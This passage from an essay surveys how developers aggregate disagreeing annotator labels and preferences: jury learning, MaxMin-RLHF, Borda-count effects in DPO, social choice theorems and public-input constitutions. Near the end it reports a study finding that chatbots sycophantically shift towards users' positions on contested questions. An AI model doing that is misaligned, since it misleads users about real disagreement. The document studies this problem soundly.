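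Zhao and colleagues also found that equal amounts of training data did not benefit groups equally. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the models became better at matching every group's most common answers. But the models had started closer to Democrats than to Republicans and improved more for Democrats, so the gap roughly doubled. The models had started further from women than from men, but improved about three times as much for women and ended closer to them. Zhao and colleagues do not regard unequal gains as unfair in themselves, since one group's answers may simply be further from what the model already does. Still, a developer who gives every group the same amount of data cannot assume that the model will represent them equally well.

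People can also be included in a dataset but unable to give the answer they want. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that if a system begins with fixed labels, people who join later can only fill in values for those labels. He calls the result "ontological flattening", in which a contested idea becomes a restricted category that people treat as neutral and cannot easily challenge. The only options for our comment are "harmful" and "not harmful", so a member of group B who thinks a word is acceptable among members but insulting from outsiders cannot record that view. Giving her answer more weight would not help, because neither option fits what she thinks.

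One of Mushkani's cases is a two-year project with 30 community organizations about images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. For training, these judgments were converted into binary preferences by majority vote, although many participants had given neutral answers. A binary preference cannot express any of the things a neutral answer might mean, such as that the images were equally good, that one was safer and the other more welcoming, or that a picture could not settle the question.

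The project did let residents help define the criteria, which is more than most annotators get to do. Mushkani accepts that every AI system has to simplify, and considers this legitimate when the system has a limited purpose, its developers document their reasons and keep a record of dissent, and the people affected can seek a revision or appeal. People have what he calls "procedural standing", rather than just supplying data, when they can contest the categories as well as choose among them.

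He illustrates this with three cases from his own companion projects, all about cities, and does not test whether opening up the categories leads to better decisions. But the basic point needs little evidence, because no weighting method can recover an answer that the form did not allow.

### Letting agreement define the groups

If the trouble is that developers choose the demographic categories, they could let the labels define the groups instead. The clustering method in *Beyond Majority Voting*, which needs only anonymous annotator IDs, works in four steps:

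1. For every pair of annotators, it measures how well they agreed on the examples that both of them labelled.
2. It converts agreement into distance, so that people who label alike are close together, and sorts the annotators into a fixed number of clusters.
3. The members of each cluster vote on each example. If they tie, another annotator breaks the tie.
4. A model learns the clusters' labels, and a majority vote among its predictions for the clusters gives the final answer.

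In a Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset, the method sorted 11 annotators into clusters of three, three and five. Across 13 hate speech datasets, the best version averaged an F1 of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for models trained on majority labels. However, the correct answers in this test were also majority labels, so the score does not measure whether clustering preserves dissent.

The method avoids assumptions about what women or older people think, but the developer still has to make several choices, starting with the number of clusters. The researchers normally set this to the smallest number of annotators on any example. They prefer an odd number to prevent ties in the final vote, and they used three or five. These practical reasons don't ensure that the number of clusters matches the number of perspectives in the data.

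Each cluster has one vote, whatever its size, so the number of clusters can change the label our comment gets. Suppose that group B's three members form one cluster because they agree on most things. With two clusters, group A forms the other, and the final vote is a tie. With three clusters, group A has to split. If it splits into three and four people, both clusters have a majority for "not harmful", and group B loses by two to one. But if the one objector in group A also disagrees with everyone else about other comments, that person may become a separate cluster, and the vote is then two to one for "harmful".

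The developer also chooses how to measure agreement and break ties. In the African hate speech data that the researchers used, the dataset's creators gave the label "hate" priority over the others when four annotators split two against two. That rule favours people who object to a post, whichever group they belong to.

Group B's members might also be spread across all three clusters and outvoted in each, and an auditor could not detect this without demographic data.

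### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers can also reduce their own discretion by fixing a rule that favours whichever group is doing worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on preference data.

They first show that ordinary RLHF already weights groups. When one reward model learns from everybody's comparisons, it fits the average

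p = Σ η_u p_u

where p_u is the share of group u that prefers one response to another, and η_u is the group's share of the data. They prove that the resulting chatbot must fall short of what a group wants by at least an amount that increases as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data becomes smaller.

Their alternative learns a separate reward model for each group. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, an algorithm can work it out. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the result settles. Training then looks for the chatbot π that achieves

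max over π of min over u of [average r_u − β × KL(π, π_ref)]

Here r_u is the reward that group u's model gives to the chatbot's responses. The KL term measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward.

In the larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated the annotators and later judged the results. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained chatbot to the original, for the first of three pairs of simulated groups.

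| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |

MaxMin served the second group, the minority in the ten-to-one data, much better without harming the first. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the separate reward models from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the first row. In that comparison, the second group gains eight points, and in the other two pairs it gains two or three. With only 50 test prompts, a gain of two or three points amounts to one or two prompts.

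Later work found that MaxMin has trouble with the groups it is meant to help. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated a small experiment in which the majority likes positive film reviews and the minority likes short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin served it roughly as well as the majority. Below that, the minority's separate reward model had too little data, so MaxMin relied on a poor estimate of what the minority wanted.

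Mukherjee and colleagues address this with a shared layer that learns traits common to all groups and separate weights for how much each group cares about them. This improved win rates by up to 20%. The method is a form of partial pooling, so it should work best when the minority cares about the same traits as other groups but weighs them differently. A concern that only the minority has would still have to be learned from the minority's own small set of labels. The method also assumes that the developer knows who belongs to each group, though an algorithm like the one in MaxMin could work out the membership.

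The developer still has to define the groups, and this choice can decide the outcome, because a rule for the worst-off group protects group B only if the developer defines it as a group. Leaving our comment up satisfies 86% of group A and nobody in group B, while removing it satisfies 14% of group A and all of group B. The worst-off group does better under removal (14% instead of 0%), so the platform removes the comment, although six of the ten annotators wanted to keep it. If the developer divides the same annotators by age instead, leaving the comment up satisfies 60% of each group and removing it satisfies 40%, so the comment stays up.

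Even when the algorithm discovers the groups, the developer still has to choose their number in advance. With one group, MaxMin becomes ordinary RLHF. With one group per annotator, either decision on our comment leaves somebody completely dissatisfied, so MaxMin gives no basis for choosing between them.

The developer also has to decide what "worst-off" means. A Bradley-Terry reward model predicts choices only from the differences between scores. Adding five points to all of group B's scores would fit that group's choices equally well, but could make another group look worst-off. So the developer has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

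*RLHF* (2025), a survey of alignment methods, describes a variant of DPO that compares losses instead. It increases the weight of whichever demographic group the model currently fits worst. This avoids the problem of the scale, but a group whose members disagree with one another or label carelessly will have a high loss whatever the model does. The method could keep giving that group more weight without fitting it any better.

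The compute needed for training may also limit how many groups a developer includes. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less compute-intensive way to combine preferences, points out that MaxMin has to train several reward models and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable. Each additional group needs another reward model, so a developer may leave out the smallest groups first.

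### The choice inside a majority vote

Every method so far leaves the developer with choices that can change the verdict. Gordon and colleagues defend jury learning on the grounds that majority voting does too. A majority vote weights each group by its share of the annotators, which usually depends on who signed up for the work. White people cast 74% of the votes in the toxicity dataset, though perhaps nobody decided that they should. Jury learning requires the practitioner to state the proportions, so other people can object to them.

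This answers part of the criticism. Jury learning requires somebody to choose the groups, but that is not a good reason to return to a method in which recruitment determines them unnoticed. The practitioner can change a jury without collecting a new dataset, if the existing one includes the right annotators. Filling the seats with real annotators also reduces the risk of essentialism.

But making a choice explicit also makes it easier to abuse. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and that selecting racist jurors would produce a racist model. One feature of the system finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If our jury has nine seats for group A and three for group B, that change is moving three seats to group B. An auditor could use this feature to check how fragile a decision is, but a platform that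 wanted to keep the comment up could use it to find out how many seats it can give group B without reversing the verdict.

A platform could also blame an unpopular decision on jurors it had picked itself. Gordon and colleagues say that organizations remain responsible for what their classifiers decide. They recommend publishing the jury composition and offering a public version of the tool, so that anyone can see what other juries would have decided. They compare the resulting debates to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American court case objects that the other side removed jurors for impermissible reasons. In their example, members of an online community test different juries and agree on one, though the method doesn't require this.

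Without such steps, only the practitioner can see the choice. Publishing the composition would let group B see that it has three of the 12 seats and argue for more. It would be even better to fix the composition before using it on disputed comments, and to publish the rejected alternatives and the verdicts they produced, because a list of seats alone doesn't show whether someone chose them to get a particular result.

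## How preserved disagreement becomes one decision

Jury learning requires developers to specify how to combine predicted votes into a verdict. Other perspectivist models often leave this step to a default setting, which usually returns the majority's answer.

### A cutoff is an aggregation rule

Suppose a soft-label model is perfectly accurate, so that for every comment its probability q equals the share of annotators who would call the comment harmful. A platform that can only keep or remove comments has to choose a cutoff t and remove a comment when q is greater than t. If t is one half, the platform removes exactly the comments that more than half of the annotators would call harmful, which is the same as a majority vote in which ties keep the comment up. A less accurate model with the same cutoff would depart from the majority only where it made mistakes.

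For our comment, q is 0.4, so a cutoff of 0.5 leaves it up. A cutoff of 0.3 removes it, with the same labels and the same model. To see what the lower cutoff implies, let h be the cost of going against one person who finds the comment harmful, and n the cost of going against one person who does not. Keeping the comment costs q × h per annotator and removing it costs (1 − q) × n. Removal is cheaper when

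q > n / (n + h)

A cutoff of 0.5 means that overriding an objector is as bad as overriding someone who sees no harm. A cutoff of 0.3 means that it is about 2.3 times (7/3) as bad. Collecting more labels cannot settle that ratio, because it depends on how bad it is to expose people to insults compared with silencing a speaker.

Lowering the cutoff does not protect group B in particular. The platform would also remove the comment if all four objectors belonged to group A. If only the three members of group B objected, q would be exactly 0.3 and the comment would stay up. A group that makes up 5% of annotators could get a comment removed on its own only if the cutoff were below 0.05, and at that level a single objection from a panel of ten would remove any comment.

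Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes or preferences into collective decisions, shows what a platform gives up when it departs from the majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 about choices between two options. Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions:

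- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity:** it treats all voters alike.
- **Neutrality:** it treats both options alike.
- **Positive responsiveness:** when voters switch to an option, the result never moves away from that option, and a tie breaks in its favour.

Any rule that lets group B win a yes-or-no vote it would lose under majority rule must therefore break one of these conditions. The 0.3 cutoff breaks neutrality, because keeping a comment up takes the support of 70% of annotators, while removing it takes only about 30%. Giving group B's members extra weight breaks anonymity. With one objector in group A, each member of group B would need a weight above 5/3 to get our comment removed.

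May's theorem does not prove that breaking one of its conditions is wrong. The encyclopedia entry notes that courts have good reason to violate neutrality when they presume a defendant innocent. A platform could similarly presume that speech should stay up, or that a possible threat should come down. Anonymity is most attractive when everyone has the same stake in the outcome, but stakes differ if the comment insults only group B.

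Condorcet's jury theorem provides a different defence of majority voting, for questions that have a correct answer. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any one voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. That could happen with a slur that most annotators do not recognize, if the added annotators come from the same pool.

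### How preference data become a vote

Training a chatbot on preference data involves a similar step. If a share p of annotators prefers response A to response B, a Bradley-Terry reward model fits the data best when

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

This difference is positive exactly when p is above one half, so a chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring response would follow the majority.

As in MaxMin, developers usually also set a penalty, β, on moving away from the starting point. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard solution, in which the trained chatbot's probability of a response y is proportional to

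π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting model. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and the starting model produces A and B equally often. With β = 1, the trained chatbot produces A 60% of the time, which matches the annotators. With β = 0.1, it produces A 98% of the time. A setting that looks purely technical therefore decides how often anyone sees the response that the minority preferred.

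With three or more responses, the result need not follow the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data. The annotator's identity is one example, because developers usually pool everyone's comparisons anonymously.

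They prove that standard training then ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average win rate, the chance that a random annotator prefers it to another response, averaged over the other responses. When the loss is at its lowest, the average win rate predicted from the scores matches the real one for each response, apart from the effect of a small penalty on large scores. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must put the responses in the same order as the real win rates do. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give each response any score.

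In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot to explain a joke containing a disputed word. The chatbot could explain it plainly, explain it with a warning about the word, or refuse. Six of ten annotators prefer the responses in that order. The other four rank the explanation with a warning first and the plain explanation last.

| Response | Preferred to plain explanation | Preferred to warning | Preferred to refusal | Average |
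|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation with warning | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators rank the plain explanation first, and it beats each alternative by six to four, but the explanation with a warning has the highest average and wins. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these figures would predict that 58% of annotators prefer the explanation with a warning to the plain one, although only 40% do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example about favourite colours, in which three of five people rank blue first but red beats it by seven points to six.

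The four objectors get their way here only because the developer included a refusal among the options. Without it, the plain explanation would win six to four, even though the refusal was nobody's first choice. The six could also win by falsely claiming to like the warning least, which would give the plain explanation the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who understand the rule have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

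Shirali and colleagues show that DPO, which needs no separate reward model, also follows the Borda count. They treated the answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions as if they were chatbot responses, and tested how much the results depend on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. Changing those frequencies could change the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the winner for 136. Every answer still appeared, and they assumed unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons would not remove the problem.

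### What the comparisons leave out

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. That information could be very valuable to low-income users.

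Suppose including the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit of value and the other 20% better off by ten. The average effect is a gain of 1.2. If the 20% gain only two units, the average effect is a loss of 0.4. In both cases, 80% of the comparisons go against the information and 20% favour it, so a developer cannot use them to tell which case is real. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

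Recording who made each comparison can help if people choose more consistently when they care more. Under this assumption, Shirali and colleagues show that linking just two comparisons by the same person lets a developer estimate how much people differ and partly correct DPO.

Suppose people from every type of user judge every pair of responses. A form of DPO can then learn the average preference correctly, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. With more than three types, any loss of this kind that learns the average correctly provably has to discard the disagreements. A developer could therefore collect a complete perspectivist dataset and then train on only the unanimous part of it. Training a reward model for each type and averaging their scores would use all the data, but it takes more compute and storage.

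Shirali and colleagues favour the average partly because preference data do not put each group's scores on a common scale, which is also a problem for MaxMin. But they call the choice of aggregation "inherently a social and policy question" and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose another remedy, distributional preference learning. The model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one, either as an average and a variance or as probabilities for a fixed set of values. A response that everyone finds mediocre and one that some people love and others hate can then have the same average but very different spreads.

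They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They did not tell the model which criterion the annotators had used for each comparison. In the average-and-variance version, the responses' texts explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% with the harmlessness data and 53% with both. The drop correctly indicated that the combined data was missing relevant information.

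The researchers then measured how often the models scored a harmful response above a safe one when a user was trying to get round the chatbot's safeguards.

| Model trained on the combined data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same range, ranked by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

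The model became safer because a different aggregation rule judged each response by its worst plausible score instead of its average; knowing the range of scores was not enough by itself. If that rule were applied to people instead of objectives, it would give both a strongly opposed minority and careless annotators something close to a veto.

A range of scores also does not show which people are at its low end. Because the method estimates each response's range separately, it does not show whether the people who dislike one response also like another. It can reveal a dispute like the one over our comment, but the developer still needs annotators' attributes to learn that group B is on the losing side, and a rule for what to do about it.

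### What Arrow's theorem rules out

May's theorem covers only two options. For three or more, the best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for turning several people's rankings into one:

1. The procedure can handle any combination of rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
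3. If everybody prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.
5. The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five. Pairwise majority voting can produce cycles. The Borda count avoids them but violates the fifth condition, as in our example, where the refusal changed the order of the other two responses. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the general lesson of later research is to relax the fifth condition, because the alternatives give some people a veto or the power to dictate. A similar theorem applies to procedures that pick only a winner.

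Arrow's theorem does not apply to a choice between keeping and removing a comment, because that choice has only two options. It also assumes complete rankings, whereas annotators typically compare a few pairs and the reward model has to generalize to responses nobody has seen. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that the classical results need adjusting before they apply to chatbot training, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls them suggestive but not decisive. So the theorem does not prove that no chatbot can treat people's preferences fairly.

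Generalizing can cause standard training to violate even the third condition. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows this for reward models that score a response by adding up weighted features, such as length or politeness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which every voter prefers one option to another, but the fitted scores rank them in the opposite order. This can happen because changing one option's score also changes the scores of others that share its features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proposes a different rule that follows unanimous preferences and, where possible, majority ones.

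Developers can also change the voting rule by changing the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs losses that approximate other voting rules, including Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. On the ten annotators' rankings above, Copeland's rule picks the plain explanation and the Borda count picks the one with a warning. The same preferences from Group B could therefore win or lose depending on which loss developers choose.

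Arrow's theorem also assumes that people provide only rankings. The encyclopedia entry describes ways around the theorem that use grades or measures of how strongly people feel. One person's "strongly agree" may not mean the same as another's, but these methods give a developer more information than a list of winners.

### One behaviour from many ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how such choices affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts. Participants scored each response from one to five on toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotypical bias, which produced 27,375 ratings. Each response had about three raters, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

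The groups differed on some of these qualities. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO on ratings from different groups and used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives'.

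The format of the ratings mattered more. Compared with the original models, training on the five-point toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242. Merging the scale into three points gave a reduction of 0.225, and reducing it to yes or no gave 0.198. The largest differences came from what the researchers did when raters disagreed:

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
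| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. This difference, 0.084, is more than twice the effect of replacing men's ratings with women's.

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, but averaging, which like majority voting reduces each response's ratings to one number, did about as well as keeping them all. The advantage over majority voting therefore seems to come from using the strength of every rating rather than from keeping the ratings separate. If two people rate a response 3 for toxicity and one rates it 5, a majority vote returns 3, while the average is 3.7, which rounds to 4. Using only unanimous cases did poorly, which is unsurprising because it discards most of the data.

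A less toxic chatbot does not necessarily reflect minority judgments. The researchers measured toxicity with one automated scorer, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and did not check whether people who had been outvoted preferred the new responses. Whichever ratings they used, each trained model behaved the same way for everyone.

### Ways to avoid a single answer

Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to make AI models reflect a range of human values instead of one average. They have proposed types of output that do not force everyone to accept the same answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* distinguishes three of these and treats personalization as a related but separate aim. The table applies them to a case where someone asks a chatbot whether our comment is harmful.

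| Approach | What the chatbot does | Who decides | What still needs a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present several views ("Overton pluralism") | Explains why some people object and others do not | The reader | Which views to include |
| Steer to a chosen view | Answers from a perspective that someone selects | The user, or the organization running the chatbot | Which perspectives to offer, and the default |
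| Match a population | Answers "harmful" 40% of the time | Whoever picks the population, then chance | Whose distribution to match |
| Personalize | Gives the answer this user would probably give | The user, through past choices | What no user may have, and effects on other people |

Presenting several views helps a minority judgment most, because group B's objection can appear in full even though it lost the vote. The developer still decides which views are reasonable enough to include. A model can look more pluralistic by listing more opinions, so the survey recommends measuring both the share of people's views that the answer covers and the share of the answer's views that people hold. Among the work it reviewed up to October 2026, four studies tested this approach against the views of a whole population, and none tested it against those of a particular country or subgroup. There is therefore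 little evidence about whether such answers would include what group B's members think.

Steering lets the user choose the perspective, provided the chatbot represents it accurately. The survey warns that naming a group can change a model's answer without bringing it any closer to what the group's members say. A fair test measures how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers, before and after steering. The developer also has to choose a default for when nobody selects a perspective, and most people may never change it.

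Matching a population gives each view a share of the answers. This may be acceptable for a chatbot, but a moderation system that did this would remove four out of ten comments like ours and leave the other six. Any reason the platform gave the four writers would apply equally to the six. Small minorities can also disappear. In one of the survey's examples, 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three different answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only 10% of people, but they are everyone who chose the third answer.

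As with the national survey predictions, errors about groups can cancel out. If two groups are the same size and a model predicts 80% for the first and 20% for the second when the true figures are the reverse, its total of 50% is still correct.

Personalization works best when a choice affects only the person who makes it, such as how long an answer should be. A platform could hide our comment from people who would object to it, including group B's members, but everyone else would still see it. If the comment encourages hostility towards group B, hiding it from them does not prevent the harm. The platform therefore has to make one decision for everyone about comments that affect people other than the reader. Personalization also depends on annotator models or something similar, which predict dissenters' judgments less accurately than other people's.

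Fleisig and colleagues argue that personalization replaces one hard question with another, which is when personalization is appropriate. Adapting a scientific explanation to a student's level is helpful, but adapting to a user's false beliefs spreads misinformation. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, add that a chatbot may adapt without anyone intending it, because training rewards agreement with the user. If a chatbot agrees both with users who find our comment harmless and with users who find it harmful, its answers as a whole reflect both views, but no single user encounters any disagreement.

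Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Both tended to move towards the user's position on contested questions and seldom gave good reasons for the change. The researchers want chatbots to point out when reasonable people disagree, and to change position in response to arguments instead of insistence. This would help with conversations, but a moderator would still have to either keep or remove a comment.

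Sometimes a better option reduces the conflict. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of one annotator who wants a response without discrimination and another who wants a short one. They may disagree about two responses but both accept a third that is short and free of discrimination. Similarly, a platform could put our comment behind a warning screen. Some of group B would probably find that insufficient and some of group A would find it excessive, so the platform would still have to choose among three options.

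### The case for deciding later

The third objection to perspectivism, that it postpones the political decision about aggregation, comes partly from its supporters. Fleisig and colleagues observe that researchers have few ways to judge a model's single output except by comparing it with an aggregated label. Researchers may describe in detail how annotators differ without ever saying whose judgment should prevail.

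Fleisig and colleagues also object to leaving the limits of acceptable disagreement unstated. If a developer asks a crowd what counts as hate speech without defining it, the aggregated answers become the definition, and its boundaries, they say, are "hard to pinpoint, let alone contest". They want developers to state openly where each task lies between a democratic extreme, where everyone's opinion counts equally, and an expert extreme, where only some people's opinions count. Community rules suit the democratic end, while questions that call for medical knowledge or lived experience belong at the expert end.

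This criticism is right about deployed systems. A platform that has put off choosing an aggregation rule still applies one whenever it removes or keeps a comment, perhaps the software's default cutoff of one half, and group B is already losing under that rule.

But there is a good reply in the idea of retrievability, which Fleisig and colleagues take from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's work on classification. Systems that preserve the voices of the people who did the classifying keep what Bowker and Star call "maximum political flexibility". In annotation, this means others can inspect a decision, contest it and make it again under a different rule. How much they can redo depends on what the developer kept.

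| Record kept | Rules that someone could apply later |
|---|---|
| Majority label only | Majority vote |
| Share of votes | Any cutoff |
| Each label with an anonymous identifier | Also weights for individuals, or clusters of people who tend to agree |
| Identifiers and sociodemographic attributes | Also weights for groups, reserved jury seats, or protection of a named group |

Suppose group B complains that the platform keeps too many comments like the one in our example. If the platform recorded the share of votes for each comment, an auditor could apply a cutoff of 0.3 to the past year's comments and count how many decisions would change. If it also recorded annotators' attributes, the auditor could check whether the change would help group B or mostly satisfy other objectors. If the platform had kept only majority labels, it would have to pay people to label everything again. Similarly,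 a developer who discards annotators' identifiers from preference data cannot later use their past choices to estimate what each type of user wants.

The value of this possibility depends first on who can use it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs, and that answering this requires institutions through which affected people can contest decisions. He notes that the communities most affected by predictive policing have the least access to correcting the model. Stored labels do not change that unless outsiders can examine them and somebody has the authority to order a new decision. Public deliberation is one possible source of that authority.

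It must also be possible to undo the decision. A platform can restore a comment it removed by mistake, although people may have left the conversation by then, but it cannot undo the effect of a threat that stayed up for a month. Retraining a chatbot costs more than changing a cutoff, so a developer has more reason to resist revisiting the choices made in training. When a decision is hard to undo, the developer should settle the rule before the system goes into use.

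Preserved labels cannot recover answers that the annotation form did not allow. They also become outdated, so applying a new rule to old labels may misrepresent what group B thinks now.

The reply is therefore strongest for published datasets. Developers may use the same data for many purposes, and its creators cannot know which aggregation rule will suit each one, so publishing the separate labels is better than choosing one rule for everybody. The reply also holds for a moderation system if the platform states its current rule, gives outsiders access to the labels with suitable privacy protection, and has to respond when they show that another rule would be fairer. It fails when a platform keeps the labels to itself and hears no appeals, because our comment then stays up just as it would if the platform had stored only "not harmful".

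## Whether democratic procedures can settle the aggregation rule

A platform that hears appeals meets one condition for settling its aggregation rule democratically, but there are others. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that any structure for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. For an aggregation rule, that comes to roughly four conditions:

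1. Someone defines the public, by stating who is entitled to take part and why.
2. Those people have a say over the question and the rule, as well as over particular cases.
3. Whoever decides gives reasons that the losing side can examine and answer.
4. People can appeal to somebody with the authority to change the result.

Collecting labels meets none of these conditions by itself. Annotators are asked whether a comment is harmful, not whether the platform should remove it, so their labels are not votes on that decision. An annotator who calls our comment harmful may still want the platform to leave it up, because she thinks moderators should tolerate some harmful speech. If one of the four objectors thinks this, a developer who counts their labels as votes will record four votes for removal when there are only three.

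### What annotators get to decide

In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) compares annotation to work on a production line. A project manager chooses the texts and controls the guidelines. A curator trains the annotators and checks their work. The annotators apply the guidelines to samples without seeing the dataset as a whole, and sometimes without knowing about the rest of the process. They have no say over the question, the aggregation rule or how their answers are used.

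Perspectivism changes what happens to the labels after annotation, but not how the annotation work is organized. Valette notes that the Perspectivist Data Manifesto condemns aggregation for destroying annotators' opinions, yet does not object to their tedious, solitary work and mentions their poor pay only in a footnote. He writes of perspectivism that "rather than fighting discrimination, it makes it visible, measurable and computable".

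The verdict is accurate but a little harsh, since group B can hardly contest a pattern of decisions that nobody has measured. But if an auditor finds that the platform overrides group B far more often than group A, somebody with authority still has to act on the finding.

Valette also warns that differences between labels can come from difficult working conditions. This matters to anyone who treats labels as political opinions, because an annotator tired after hundreds of hateful posts may give answers she would not defend in a meeting.

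He proposes replacing much of this work with skilled analysis of whole texts. For hate speech, researchers might collect every tweet by an author known as a habitual hater, instead of asking annotators to label single tweets. That could make the job better and safer. But someone first has to decide who counts as a habitual hater, so the contested judgment moves from a crowd to an expert. A developer could improve the job without making the aggregation rule fairer, or the reverse.

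### A constitution from public input

Some developers have asked the public about general principles instead of single examples. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. It builds on Constitutional AI, a method in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and trains a chatbot to prefer responses that fit them. In this experiment, members of the public supplied the principles.

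The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the survey company did not track it. They also admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, since pilot tests without this filter had attracted more junk submissions. Huang and colleagues doubted that the filter would bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But having heard of a product is a much weaker test than having discussed and read about the technology. The filter excluded people who knew little about AI, although chatbots may affect them too.

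Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles could not satisfy, which left 275.

To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, with about two thirds in the larger one. They then calculated each statement's group-aware consensus, which is

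GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s)

This measure multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group g agrees with statement s. Strong dissent in even a small group lowers the score, so Huang and colleagues wanted the measure to help prevent a "tyranny of the majority". They selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723.

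Some invented cases show what this rule protects.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly popular | 90% | 85% | 0.77 | In |
| Popular only with the larger group | 95% | 50% | 0.48 | Out |
| Priority of the smaller group | 60% | 100% | 0.60 | Out |
| Opposed by a tenth of the larger group, popular with everyone else | 85.5% | 95% | 0.81 | In |

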